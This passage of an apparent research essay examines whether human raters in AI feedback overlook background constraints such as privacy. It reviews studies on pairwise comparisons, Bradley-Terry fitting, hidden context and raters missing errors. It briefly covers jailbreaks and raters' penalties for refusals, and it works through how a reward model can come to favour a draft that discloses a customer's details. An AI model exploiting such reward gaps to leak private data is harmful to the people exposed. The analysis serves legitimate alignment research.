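The 46.8% figure comes from the estimates of students who saw the full tree, not from garage records, and the full tree may have distorted those estimates. In 2005 Fox and Clemen argued that people who assign probabilities to a set of categories lean towards an even split. Someone who split 100 points evenly would give the missing causes and "all other problems" 57 points on the full tree but only 25 on the pruned one, even if they had forgotten nothing. So a longer list might remind people of causes they had overlooked, or it might just raise their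 estimates for whatever it mentions.

The benefit of a reminder can also wear off quickly. In *The benefits of deciding now and not later*, Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues (2023) gave students a buying guide that explained eight attributes of air conditioners. The students then saw two models, described only by four attributes that were not in the guide, and either chose one or put off the choice to collect more information. Afterwards they divided 100 points of importance among those four attributes and "all other attributes".

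| When the students chose | Points for "all other attributes" | Confidence (1 to 9) | Put off the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading the guide | 20.2 | 5.2 | 49% |
| A week after reading the guide | 14.2 | 6.9 | 30% |
| Without ever seeing the guide | 14.8 | 5.8 | 46% |

After a week, the students were no better at noticing the gap than students who had never seen the guide, but they were more confident. About half of the delayed group did not return for the second session, so the groups may not be fully comparable, though the researchers found no demographic difference between those who returned and those who didn't. In a similar experiment with cable television plans, there was also a drop over a week, from 20.1 points to 11.8.

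These students had preferences but lacked facts about the products. They could notice a missing fact only if they remembered that the attribute mattered. A rater who reads a company's privacy guidelines on the first day and then judges drafts for a month may face the same problem.

### Attributes that people see and ignore

Economists have studied a related problem in choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose repeatedly between options with varying attributes. An angler might choose between fishing trips that differ in price, length and the number of fish the angler can keep. A statistical model then estimates how much weight people give each attribute. The standard analysis assumes respondents consider every attribute. When they ignore one or more, economists call it attribute non-attendance.

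Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, describe two ways to detect it. Researchers can ask respondents which attributes they ignored, or they can infer it from the pattern of choices. The usual model gives each option the value

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

where x is the level of an attribute and β is its weight. To infer non-attendance, researchers assume that respondents belong to hidden classes. One class uses all the weights, while the others have some weights fixed at zero. The model then estimates the mixture of classes that best explains the choices. With k attributes, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of attention.

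Estimates of how many respondents ignore attributes are high but vary widely. In Petrolia and Hwang's review of 32 articles, an average of 47% of respondents considered every attribute, but individual estimates ranged from 6% to 100%. On average, 42% ignored at least one attribute other than cost, and 30% ignored cost. Another review, of 20 environmental studies, put the share who ignored cost at between 60% and 90%. Hindsley and colleagues estimated that 24% of respondents ignored every attribute in a survey about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida, and 45% did so in one about charter fishing trips.

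Pooling people who ignore an attribute with people who attend to it pulls the attribute's estimated weight towards zero. In the Sarasota Bay survey, this shrank the weight on the tax that would pay for the restoration more than the weights on the environmental benefits, so people appeared willing to pay more than they were. Allowing for non-attendance lowered the estimates of willingness to pay by 15% to 20%. A reward model that pools raters who notice privacy breaches with raters who don't could understate the importance of privacy for the same reason.

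But a zero weight doesn't show that someone forgot a preference. *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports that some respondents ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them. And because people in the inattentive class in the Sarasota Bay and fishing analyses ignore everything, that class would also include people who answered at random. Bond and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking people whether the missing objective mattered to them.

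### What people leave out of an open answer

The PRISM dataset of chatbot ratings also includes a task similar to Bond and colleagues' listing task. Its creators asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences the characteristics it should consistently have. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* sorted the answers by the values they mentioned. It found that 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, no more than 23% asked for any other value, and only 2% asked for privacy.

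PRISM's participants also rated the importance of attributes from a list. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports the average ratings for the 1,396 people it analyzed. The table compares these ratings with the open answers, although the categories match only roughly.

| Value | Asked for it in an open answer | Average importance from a list (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
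| Factual accuracy | 49% | 88.7 |
| Safety | 21% | 80.5 |
| Multiple viewpoints | 10% | 76.0 |
| Creativity | 9% | 69.8 |

The columns use different units, so the difference between them is meaningless. But an average safety rating of 80.5 is possible only if at least 61% of people rated safety above the midpoint of the scale. Since 21% asked for safety in their own words, about 40% or more must have rated it above the midpoint without asking for it. The list also did not lead people to endorse everything equally, since the average importance of reflecting the participant's own values or culture was only 54.2.

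Privacy was not among the seven attributes that Chen and colleagues analysed, so there is no such comparison for the 2% who asked for it. Suppose that a share h of people hold a value, that each of them mentions it with probability m, and that nobody else does. Among the people who don't mention it, the share who hold it anyway is

h(1 − m) / (1 − hm)

If 90% of people care about privacy and 2% of all respondents mention it, then m is about 0.022 and the formula gives an 89.8% chance that someone who didn't mention privacy cares about it, barely below the original 90%. But 2% would also mention it if only 2% of people cared and all of them said so, in which case everyone else would be indifferent. We can't tell from the open answers which of these is true.

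*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* treats its answers, which averaged 40 words, as whatever was at the top of people's minds, perhaps because of recent news. It suggests that people may not mention features they want but usually get, because they take them for granted. That seems plausible for privacy, but it can't be a general rule. The researchers were surprised to find politeness among the most requested values, at 22%, even though chatbots were already polite. The counts are approximate, since two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

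The wording of the question mattered too. It asked whether the AI should behave differently in different contexts, and gave professional assistance and storytelling as examples. Many respondents asked for different behaviour in those two settings. The examples may have reminded them of something they already wanted, or given them the idea.

### Did the list create the preferences?

The same doubt is the main objection to the master-list studies. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick extra items to look thorough, and that items ticked for appearance's sake were unlikely to receive high importance ratings. Even if the students were sincere, though, the list itself may have suggested aims to them. A student might read "availability of electives", sincerely decide it matters and rank it third, without having cared about it an hour earlier.

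The dispute reflects a larger one about what preferences are. Slovic defends the constructed view, that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. In 1996 Charles Plott, one of the economists who had tried to discredit preference reversals, set out an alternative called the discovered preference hypothesis. He proposed that people have consistent preferences but don't know them well at first. Their early choices are impulsive and confused, and practice, feedback and real incentives bring them closer to what they want. On this view, a master list helps people discover their preferences faster.

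The market experiments in which preference reversals disappeared fit Plott's hypothesis. But people may have learned from the penalties to be consistent, rather than discovered what they had wanted from the start. A student may tick an objective they hadn't listed whether people discover their preferences or construct them. If people discover them, more experience should eventually lead them to the same answers across different lists and procedures, but if they construct them, the answers may go on depending on the procedure.

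Some cases may also fall between forgetting a preference and having one suggested. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguished in 1994 between a belief someone already holds without thinking about it and a readiness to form that belief once the question arises. Preferences seem to allow the same distinction. One rater may have objected for years to companies that gossip about their customers, but failed to think of it while comparing drafts. Another may never have considered the matter but would object immediately, because they believe that people's private affairs are their own. The second rater has not forgotten a preference, but asking about privacy would not give them a new value either. Both raters hold the privacy rule as a background constraint, because both would endorse it if asked.

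Some observations would help to separate forgetting from suggestion.

| What to look at | Expected if the person forgot | Expected if the list suggested it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before the list | The person mentioned the aim or acted on it | No sign of it |
| A general prompt that doesn't name the aim | The person comes up with it | The person needs to see it named |
| Plausible items that few people care about | The person rejects them | The person accepts them too |
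| Lists that push in opposite directions | The same preference under each list | The preference follows the list |
| A choice in which the aim has a cost | The person gives something up for it | The person gives up little or nothing |

The students in Studies 1 and 2 had already chosen a school, which gave Bond and colleagues a good opportunity to look at past behaviour. But the researchers didn't ask which details each student had looked up before applying.

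General prompts provide some evidence that people forget aims they already hold. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives when told that important ones were missing and challenged to do better. The challenge named no objectives, so it couldn't have suggested a particular one, though people under pressure might still have invented some.

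Study 3 included a limited test with unimportant items. The researchers added "allows me to mentor other employees" to the objectives students rated, although it was not on the master list and no student had mentioned it. It averaged only 2.9 out of 9, so the students did not rate everything they were shown as important. The researchers also added "helps me improve my communication skills", which only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, even though most of the students had passed over it a few days earlier, so people seem to give an objective some importance when they see it on a list. That tendency would not explain why the objectives students had ticked but not listed themselves averaged 6.8, about two points higher.

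To see whether the preferences affect behaviour, Chen and colleagues compared the importance that PRISM's participants gave to attributes with the scores they later gave to chatbot replies. Participants who gave an attribute relatively high importance tended to favour models that other people perceived as strong on it. However, the effect was small, and on average the researchers detected no link with the text features they had chosen to represent each attribute. The ratings from the list therefore had some relation to behaviour, but answering the list may itself have influenced how people scored the replies.

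A preference that fades after the list is gone would be harder to interpret. The students who read about air conditioners gave less weight to absent attributes a week later, but either a suggestion could have worn off or they could have forgotten a real concern again. A preference that persisted would be more informative, provided that nobody showed people the list again. Study 2 did not test this, because the email a week later repeated each student's top ten.

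The master-list studies probably reflect both forgetting and suggestion, but nobody has measured the proportions. The case for forgetting is strongest for the objectives people ranked highest. It is hard to believe that a third of the executives in Study 2 got their most important reason for choosing a business school from the questionnaire, though some of them could more plausibly have picked up their ninth or tenth reason that way.

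### When reflection has more than one ending

According to query theory, the order in which people consider questions can change how much they value something. This is a reason to doubt that reflection leads to a definite answer, which the standard of considered preference assumes. For example, two raters might think carefully about whether a reply about a broken kettle may mention other customers. One thinks first about the worried customer and concludes that a reassuring story is fine if it leaves out the name. The other thinks first about Mrs Okafor and concludes that her complaint should stay private even if she isn't named. Both have considered everything they regard as relevant, yet each might have reached the other's conclusion by considering the two customers in the opposite order.

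At least one of them has more thinking to do if Plott is right. But if Slovic is right, both may have finished, and one option is to judge the procedure instead of the answer. Payne, Bettman and Schkade proposed in 1999 that researchers who help people construct preferences should follow standards for doing it well, something like a building code. For AI feedback, whoever writes the code would have considerable influence over the result, because a developer who decides that raters should think about the customer first has already biased the answer.

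Another option is to count a considered preference as definite only where different reasonable ways of reflecting agree. The two raters disagree about anonymous stories, but both would forbid a reply that names Mrs Okafor and gives her address. If raters choose such a reply because they overlooked the name, their feedback omits a preference they hold whichever way they reflect. They have no settled preference about anonymous stories, so their feedback can't omit one. Someone still has to decide which ways of reflecting are reasonable, and this approach ignores preferences that are sincere but fragile.

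Even a preference that people state may be unsettled in this way. Most PRISM respondents who asked for truthfulness used only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves wanted different things, including expert consensus, a hearing for all sides, and unpopular facts. Someone who wrote only "accurate" may have a firm view about what an AI model should do when experts disagree with popular opinion, or may never have had to decide.

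## What can pairwise comparisons reveal about a constraint nobody is thinking of?

People who write an open answer can at least bring up privacy themselves. Raters who compare two drafts can only pick one, so their views on privacy don't show up in the data unless those views change which draft they pick. For that to happen, the drafts must differ on privacy and the raters must notice the difference.

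### Rules that every draft obeys

Suppose a rater scores a reply by multiplying each attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

r = w₁ × warmth + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × disclosure

Disclosure is 1 if the reply gives away another customer's details and 0 otherwise. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁ × (difference in warmth) + w₂ × (difference in completeness) + w₃ × (difference in disclosure)

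If neither draft discloses anything, the last difference is zero, so w₃ values of −10, 0 and 10 all give each choice the same probability. Comparing such drafts therefore provides no information about w₃, however many pairs raters compare. The same is true if both drafts in every pair disclose something.

Suppose the rater's true weights are 1 for warmth, 1 for completeness and −10 for disclosure. A developer with enough comparisons of discreet drafts can learn the first two weights accurately. Those comparisons don't determine the third, but fitting procedures often start weights near zero or pull them towards it, so assume the third stays at zero. The system then writes a draft that is one unit warmer than the alternative and equally complete, but names Mrs Okafor.

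| | True weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of warmth | +1 | +1 |
| Same completeness | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure | −10 | 0 |
| Lead over the other draft | −9 | +1 |

A rater who noticed the name would choose this draft about once in 8,000 comparisons, but the fitted model predicts they would choose it 73% of the time. Testing the model on more pairs of discreet drafts wouldn't expose the mistake, because its predictions for those pairs are correct.

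Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version of this for scores that are weighted sums. More comparisons reduce the error in the weights, but the guarantee covers only the directions in which the compared options differ. They also construct a four-option case in which a system that picks the option with the highest fitted score falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from.

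A more cautious method succeeds in that case. It gives each option the lowest score reasonably compatible with the data, so options unlike anything in the comparisons score poorly. If w₃ could be anywhere from −10 to 10, the draft that names Mrs Okafor would score nine points below the discreet one, and the system would avoid it. But the method would also penalize a harmless novelty, such as an offer to phone the customer, if no pair had differed on it. Zhu and colleagues see similar caution in the penalty that InstructGPT's developers applied when the system drifted from its starting model.

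In practice an undetermined weight is unlikely to be exactly zero, because a reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. They looked at which one-word answers scored highest for questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model favoured variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and persisted through much of the training. One-word answers are very different from customer service replies, but these results suggest that the base model determines the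 weights that the comparisons don't. It may well supply a negative weight for disclosure, and the raters' choices would have had no part in setting its size.

Comparisons also can't separate the effects of two attributes that always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make this point in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which treats the attributes of a reply as possible causes of the rater's choice. Suppose raters like stories about other customers (a weight of 3), but every draft with such a story also names the customer (a weight of −10). The comparisons determine only the total, −7. A model that attributes all of it to the story would penalise harmless anonymous stories but not a bare list of names.

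### What varies in real datasets

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which concern attributes that vary within its pairs, from the preferences its raters express. They analysed seven datasets with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that described each pair using about four of 32 features. Raters for PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, had the same instructions, but PRISM's replies varied mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic, while Community Alignment's varied more in content, such as whether travel advice emphasised sustainability. This is probably because PRISM's creators sampled replies independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's creators asked one model for four replies with diverse values.

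A developer can run this analysis before paying any raters. But a list of 32 features covers the common differences between replies, so a breach of privacy in one pair out of ten thousand would probably not get its own feature.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that a lack of variety among replies can hide widespread preferences. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among replies written to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely, while 21 language models answering the same requests in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. When a model produced four replies in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Standard training methods struggled to learn a preference for such replies from the PRISM dataset, even though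 its replies came from 21 models. When the researchers asked a single model for four replies with diverse values, the set included a traditional one 60% of the time, and the same training methods did much better.

So people already held these preferences, but the set of replies they were shown had concealed them. Background constraints are probably harder to uncover this way. A request for diverse values may produce a religious reply and a secular one, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a reply that leaks a customer's address.

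Even after somebody adds such replies, the comparisons may show that disclosure is bad without showing how bad. With a true weight of −10, a rater who notices the breach would reject a disclosing draft more than 99% of the time, even if it were four units warmer. A few dozen unanimous rejections would fit a weight of −10 or −20 almost equally well. *ResponseRank* gives the classical condition for a fixed set of options: the data determine Bradley-Terry scores, up to a constant, only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. A draft that never wins fails this condition because no chain can start from it. To measure the weight, a developer would need pairs in which the disclosing draft has enough other merits that raters sometimes choose it.

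### Rules that raters overlook

Now suppose that some drafts do disclose something, but raters don't notice. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two options only on the attributes that stand out for that pair. Their model gives the log odds of choosing option i over option j, which is the logarithm of the chance of choosing i divided by the chance of choosing j, as

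Σ wₖ × (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)

where xᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for option i, and the sum includes only the attributes that stand out. In the version they tested, these are the t attributes on which the two options differ most, for some fixed number t. If t includes every attribute, the result is the ordinary weighted-sum model.

Bower and Balzano prove that pairwise choices can determine all the weights only if the differences that stand out across all the pairs span every attribute. The choices therefore can't determine the weight of an attribute that never stands out, just as they can't for one that never varies.

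But a developer who fits the standard model will not find the weight on disclosure undetermined. The drafts differ on disclosure and the choices are unaffected, as they would be if raters didn't care about it. The fitted weight goes to zero, and more comparisons only make that estimate more precise. Zhu and colleagues' cautious method doesn't help here, because it is cautious only about weights that appear undetermined by the data.

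Selective attention can also make choices cyclic, so that raters choose draft A over B, B over C, and C over A. This can happen even when every attribute has a weight of 1, if raters consider only the attribute with the largest difference between the two drafts.

| Attribute | Draft X | Draft Y | Draft Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Completeness | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
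| Total | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Raters prefer X to Y for its warmth, Y to Z for its completeness, and Z to X for its accuracy, because in each case the pair differs most on that attribute. The preferred draft leads by two points on it, so raters choose that draft 88% of the time, although the three drafts are equally good.

Bower and Balzano tested their model on judgements of how compact US legislative districts look on a map. In one case, everyone chose district A over B and 67% chose B over C, but only 70% chose A over C. Under the standard model, A should have beaten C at least as decisively as it beat B. Context could even reverse a result. Of the 20 pairs of districts that people judged both alone and within a larger set, four came out in opposite orders.

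After training on 5,150 comparisons, the salient feature model matched people's full rankings better than the ordinary weighted-sum model on six of seven test sets. It did no better on a second dataset, about shoes. The model also assumes that the developer already knows which attributes stand out in each pair. The rule that the attributes with the largest differences stand out is plausible for shapes on a map, but a single name in a long reply may matter a great deal while barely changing the text.

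### One set of choices, several explanations

In Xing's model, the log odds are η + β × Δ, where η is a default push, β is attention, and Δ is the true difference. The model doesn't specify which attributes people notice, and both attention and the default can vary from pair to pair.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every pair. In Xing's example, three items, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default push. The constant c is small, and the last column uses c = 0.4.

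| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Choose the better item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | c | c | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | c/2 | c | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5c | 5c | 88% |

When log odds are small, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is nearly the same as choosing scores whose differences come as close as possible to the log odds, in the sense of least squares. Set C's score to zero and suppose the three pairs are equally common. The best scores for A and B then satisfy

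2r(A) − r(B) = 2c and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4c

which gives 8/3 × c for A and 10/3 × c for B. The fitted model ranks B first, although A is better and most people choose A over B. The approximation isn't to blame, since at c = 0.4 the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. B gets its high score from an easy victory over C, while A's larger advantage over C is hard to see.

The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If raters compared B with C only a quarter as often as they compared the other pairs, the same approximation would rank A first, even though the raters' preferences hadn't changed.

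Xing gives a test for whether any set of scores can reproduce the choices exactly. Go round a cycle of items and add up the log odds. If they come from scores, the sum is

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

because everything cancels. Conversely, suppose every cycle sums to zero. Give one item a score of zero, and give each other item the sum of the log odds along any path from it to that item. Two paths can't disagree, because together they would form a cycle with a sum other than zero. These scores then reproduce every log odds exactly. In Xing's example the sum is c + 5c − c = 5c, so no scores fit. For drafts X, Y and Z above it is 6.

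A single score is inadequate if the comparisons fail this test, but it can still be wrong if they pass. They pass when raters' attention is evenly spread, since this only shrinks all the differences by the same factor. They also pass when raters overlook disclosure in every pair, because the raters are then consistent. The test can therefore detect patchy attention but not a rule that no rater thinks of.

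Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and default. For any true values and levels of attention, the model reproduces the data exactly if the default for each pair is set to η = log odds − β × Δ. For example, suppose 73% of raters choose the draft that is one unit warmer and names Mrs Okafor, which means log odds of about 1. The model fits that result equally well if β × Δ is 1 and the default is 0, or if β × Δ is 0 and the default is 1.

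| Explanation | True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters don't mind the disclosure | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Raters miss it, and warmth sways them | −9 | 0 | +1 |
| Raters half-notice it, and warmth sways them more | −9 | 0.1 | +1.9 |

All three give the same 73%. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any true values that agree with the majority in every pair can still fit the choices, given suitable levels of attention. A larger reward model or more choices of the same kind would not reduce the ambiguity. To resolve it, a developer needs an assumption or a measurement from outside the choices.

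Low attention increases the number of comparisons a developer needs, even when the developer knows the level of attention and there is no default. The number needed to tell which of two drafts is better grows with 1/(β² × Δ²), where β is attention and Δ is the difference between the drafts in points, so halving attention quadruples it. If one draft is better by nine points but attention is only 0.01, raters choose it about 52% of the time. A developer who goes by the majority then needs roughly 1,300 comparisons of that pair to keep the risk of error to 5%.

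### Evidence from votes and response times

To see whether real choices fail the cycle test, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Xing split the log odds into a part that scores could reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Noise alone would produce a remainder of 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

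The misfit is real but small. The best scores lose about 0.003 bits of information per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200, but weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

It is also weak evidence about attention. Xing acknowledges that the votes pool many people and many requests, and that pooling alone could produce cycles. Three fully attentive raters could produce one over drafts X, Y and Z if one cared only about warmth, one only about completeness and one only about accuracy. Two of the three would prefer Y to X, two would prefer X to Z, and two would prefer Z to Y. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one that selective attention produced.

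Xing's second dataset allows a closer look at individuals because the right answers are known. In an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference between the bars affected some people's log odds six times as much as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have looked at it longer because they were already leaning towards it.

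Xing suggests that developers record response times to help tell near ties from large differences that raters can't easily see. That might work when a rater senses something is wrong and hesitates. But the people judging bars knew they were supposed to judge angles, whereas a rater who skims past Mrs Okafor's name may find the choice easy and answer quickly. The fast response would then look like a clear preference for the warmer draft.

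### When only some raters notice

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the rater's identity, their instructions or a lapse of judgement. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on their choices leads the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grants.

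They prove that, when all pairs are equally common, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning against the other options. This explains Xing's reversal. At c = 0.4, A wins 60% of the time against both rivals, but B wins 40% of the time against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%, so the model ranks B above A.

Whether a rater notices a breach of privacy is hidden context as well. Return to the draft that is one unit warmer but discloses something, and suppose a share p of raters notice. To them it is nine points worse than the other draft, and to everyone else it is one point better. Its average lead is

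(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

which is negative once more than 10% of raters notice. But if each rater simply picks the draft they like more, the disclosing draft wins until more than half of them notice. When 30% notice, it trails by two points on average and still gets 70% of the choices. A choice records which draft the rater preferred but not by how much, so nine points of objection count for no more than one point of extra warmth. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from choices with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

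Under mild conditions, hidden context does not distort the ranking if it adds the same kind of random noise to every option. General tiredness may add noise of this kind, but a tendency to overlook breaches of privacy does not, because it affects only the replies that contain one.

One response is to model each rater separately, but a single person's choices may contain too little information. Chen and colleagues split each PRISM participant's conversations into two random halves and estimated how much the participant weighted text features in each half. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The reasons participants reported for their choices were much more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76.

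Siththaranjan and colleagues propose instead that a reward model should estimate a range of possible scores for each reply. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without including in the reward model's input which criterion each rater had used. In one version of the method, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop revealed that the model's input was missing something that affected the ratings.

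They then scored each reply by the bottom of its range to help with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a system's safety training. A standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of these requests, and the best cautious version did so for 13%. Accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Choices can't determine the scale of the ranges, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the averages and spreads become identifiable once the developer also knows how likely each reply is to clear two fixed thresholds of quality.

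A range of scores could help the kettle company if 30% of raters notice the disclosure. Their objections would widen the range for the draft that names Mrs Okafor, and a cautious system would avoid that draft. If no rater notices the disclosure, there is no disagreement to widen the range, and the labels are identical to those from raters who don't mind it.

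## Do people who rate AI outputs show this bias?

Choices alone can't show whether raters overlooked something or didn't care about it, so studies of real raters need to compare those choices with other evidence, such as answers to a different question about the same outputs or to the same question on another day.

### Scores against choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two ways of judging 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored replies one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw both replies in a pair and picked the better one or called them equal. Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. The researchers pooled three people's answers to each question and turned the scores into verdicts, so that a reply with a 5 beats a reply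 with a 4. The two methods gave different verdicts for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's text gives 58%, but its table shows that figure for an AI judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo.)

Most of these disagreements involve ties. The table separates them from reversals, in which the two methods favoured opposite replies. The last column shows the results expected if each method produced ties and winners as often as it did, but independently of the other.

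| | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 33.0% |
| Tie under one method only | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 20.4% |

The two methods agreed somewhat more often than chance would predict, and produced opposite winners less often. When both produced a winner, it was the same reply 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But a tie under one method barely predicted a tie under the other.

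Crowdworkers doing the same task also disagreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues compared the majority choice of three workers with the choice of a fourth, gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Agreement between the two methods, scored the same way, is 63.1%. The comparison is rough because pooling three people on each side should have made the methods agree more, but ordinary disagreement between people could still account for most of the 59.4%. Replies in reversed pairs also had closer scores than those in consistent pairs, as expected if people were choosing almost at random between replies of similar quality.

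In another task, workers scored both replies side by side on the 1 to 7 scale. Their verdicts differed from those implied by separate scores for 58% of 500 pairs. The design resembles Hsee's comparison of joint and separate evaluation, but the differences don't follow a clear direction as Hsee's did. In one pair, people choosing between the replies favoured the denser one, while people scoring it alone marked it down for being dense and ignoring the task. In a pair described in the paper's abstract, density raised a reply's score, but accuracy decided the choice. Salience bias would be easier to infer if one method regularly favoured the same attribute.

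One sign points to a systematic difference between scoring replies and choosing between them. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. They used each to select the best of 64 replies to 553 new requests, and people judged the selections against replies from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between replies, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored replies separately, the model trained on choices gained 4.3 points and the one trained on scores gained 5. If scoring were only a noisier form of choosing, both gains should have shrunk in similar proportion. But differences of a few points on 553 requests are suggestive at best, and they don't show which method leaves out more of raters' preferences.

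### Errors that barely lower the score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined which errors an overall score reflects. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

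Refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered it much less. This fits the idea that raters give too little weight to whatever is hard to notice, since a factual error takes more work to find than a refusal. But unreliable error marking could also explain the result. The people marking errors agreed closely about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about facts (0.64). If they often marked facts wrongly, their marks would predict the scores poorly even if the separate group giving the scores had penalized every real error.

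Harmful content and bad grammar had no weight, but Hosking and colleagues point out that such errors appeared in fewer than 1% of the outputs. A developer who read the weights as priorities would conclude that these raters didn't care about harm, when they had seen almost nothing harmful.

Their second experiment tested more directly what people notice. Hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones. The crowdworkers were asked about factual errors, so they had not forgotten that accuracy matters. They missed errors they were looking for, and a reminder to consider accuracy would probably have helped them less than a fact-check. The researchers acknowledge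 that their own judgments are not strictly unbiased.

Workers' judgements of each error were not completely independent, even when they were asked about each one separately. As a check, the researchers included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, despite instructions to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad overall impression seems to affect the answers to specific questions. A good one might too, so a graceful apology to the kettle customer could make a worker less likely to mark the disclosure of Mrs Okafor's details as an error.

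Movva and colleagues estimate that refusing a request lowers a reply's win rate in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, after adjusting for length, and that votes there often favour toxic content. Raters for HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, instead penalised replies that went along with violent or illegal requests, lowering their win rate by 14 points. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the Arena data, the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by 37% with no loss of general performance.

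When Arena's voters prefer a toxic reply to a refusal, the refusal may have been so conspicuous that they forgot about harm. But these voters write their own requests, so they may simply have wanted the toxic content. The success of relabelling doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new labels would raise a safety score whether or not the voters shared the standard behind them. An effect in the Community Alignment dataset is just as hard to interpret. Emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points, but some of those raters may care about the environment and still have found the emphasis unhelpful in the answer they were reading.

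### What raters assume about the user and the system

Raters often have to guess at facts that a request leaves out. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether coffee is good for you. A reply about antioxidants and alertness might be fine for most people but not for someone with high blood pressure. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions and answers for 1,881 such requests, with an average of about nine per request.

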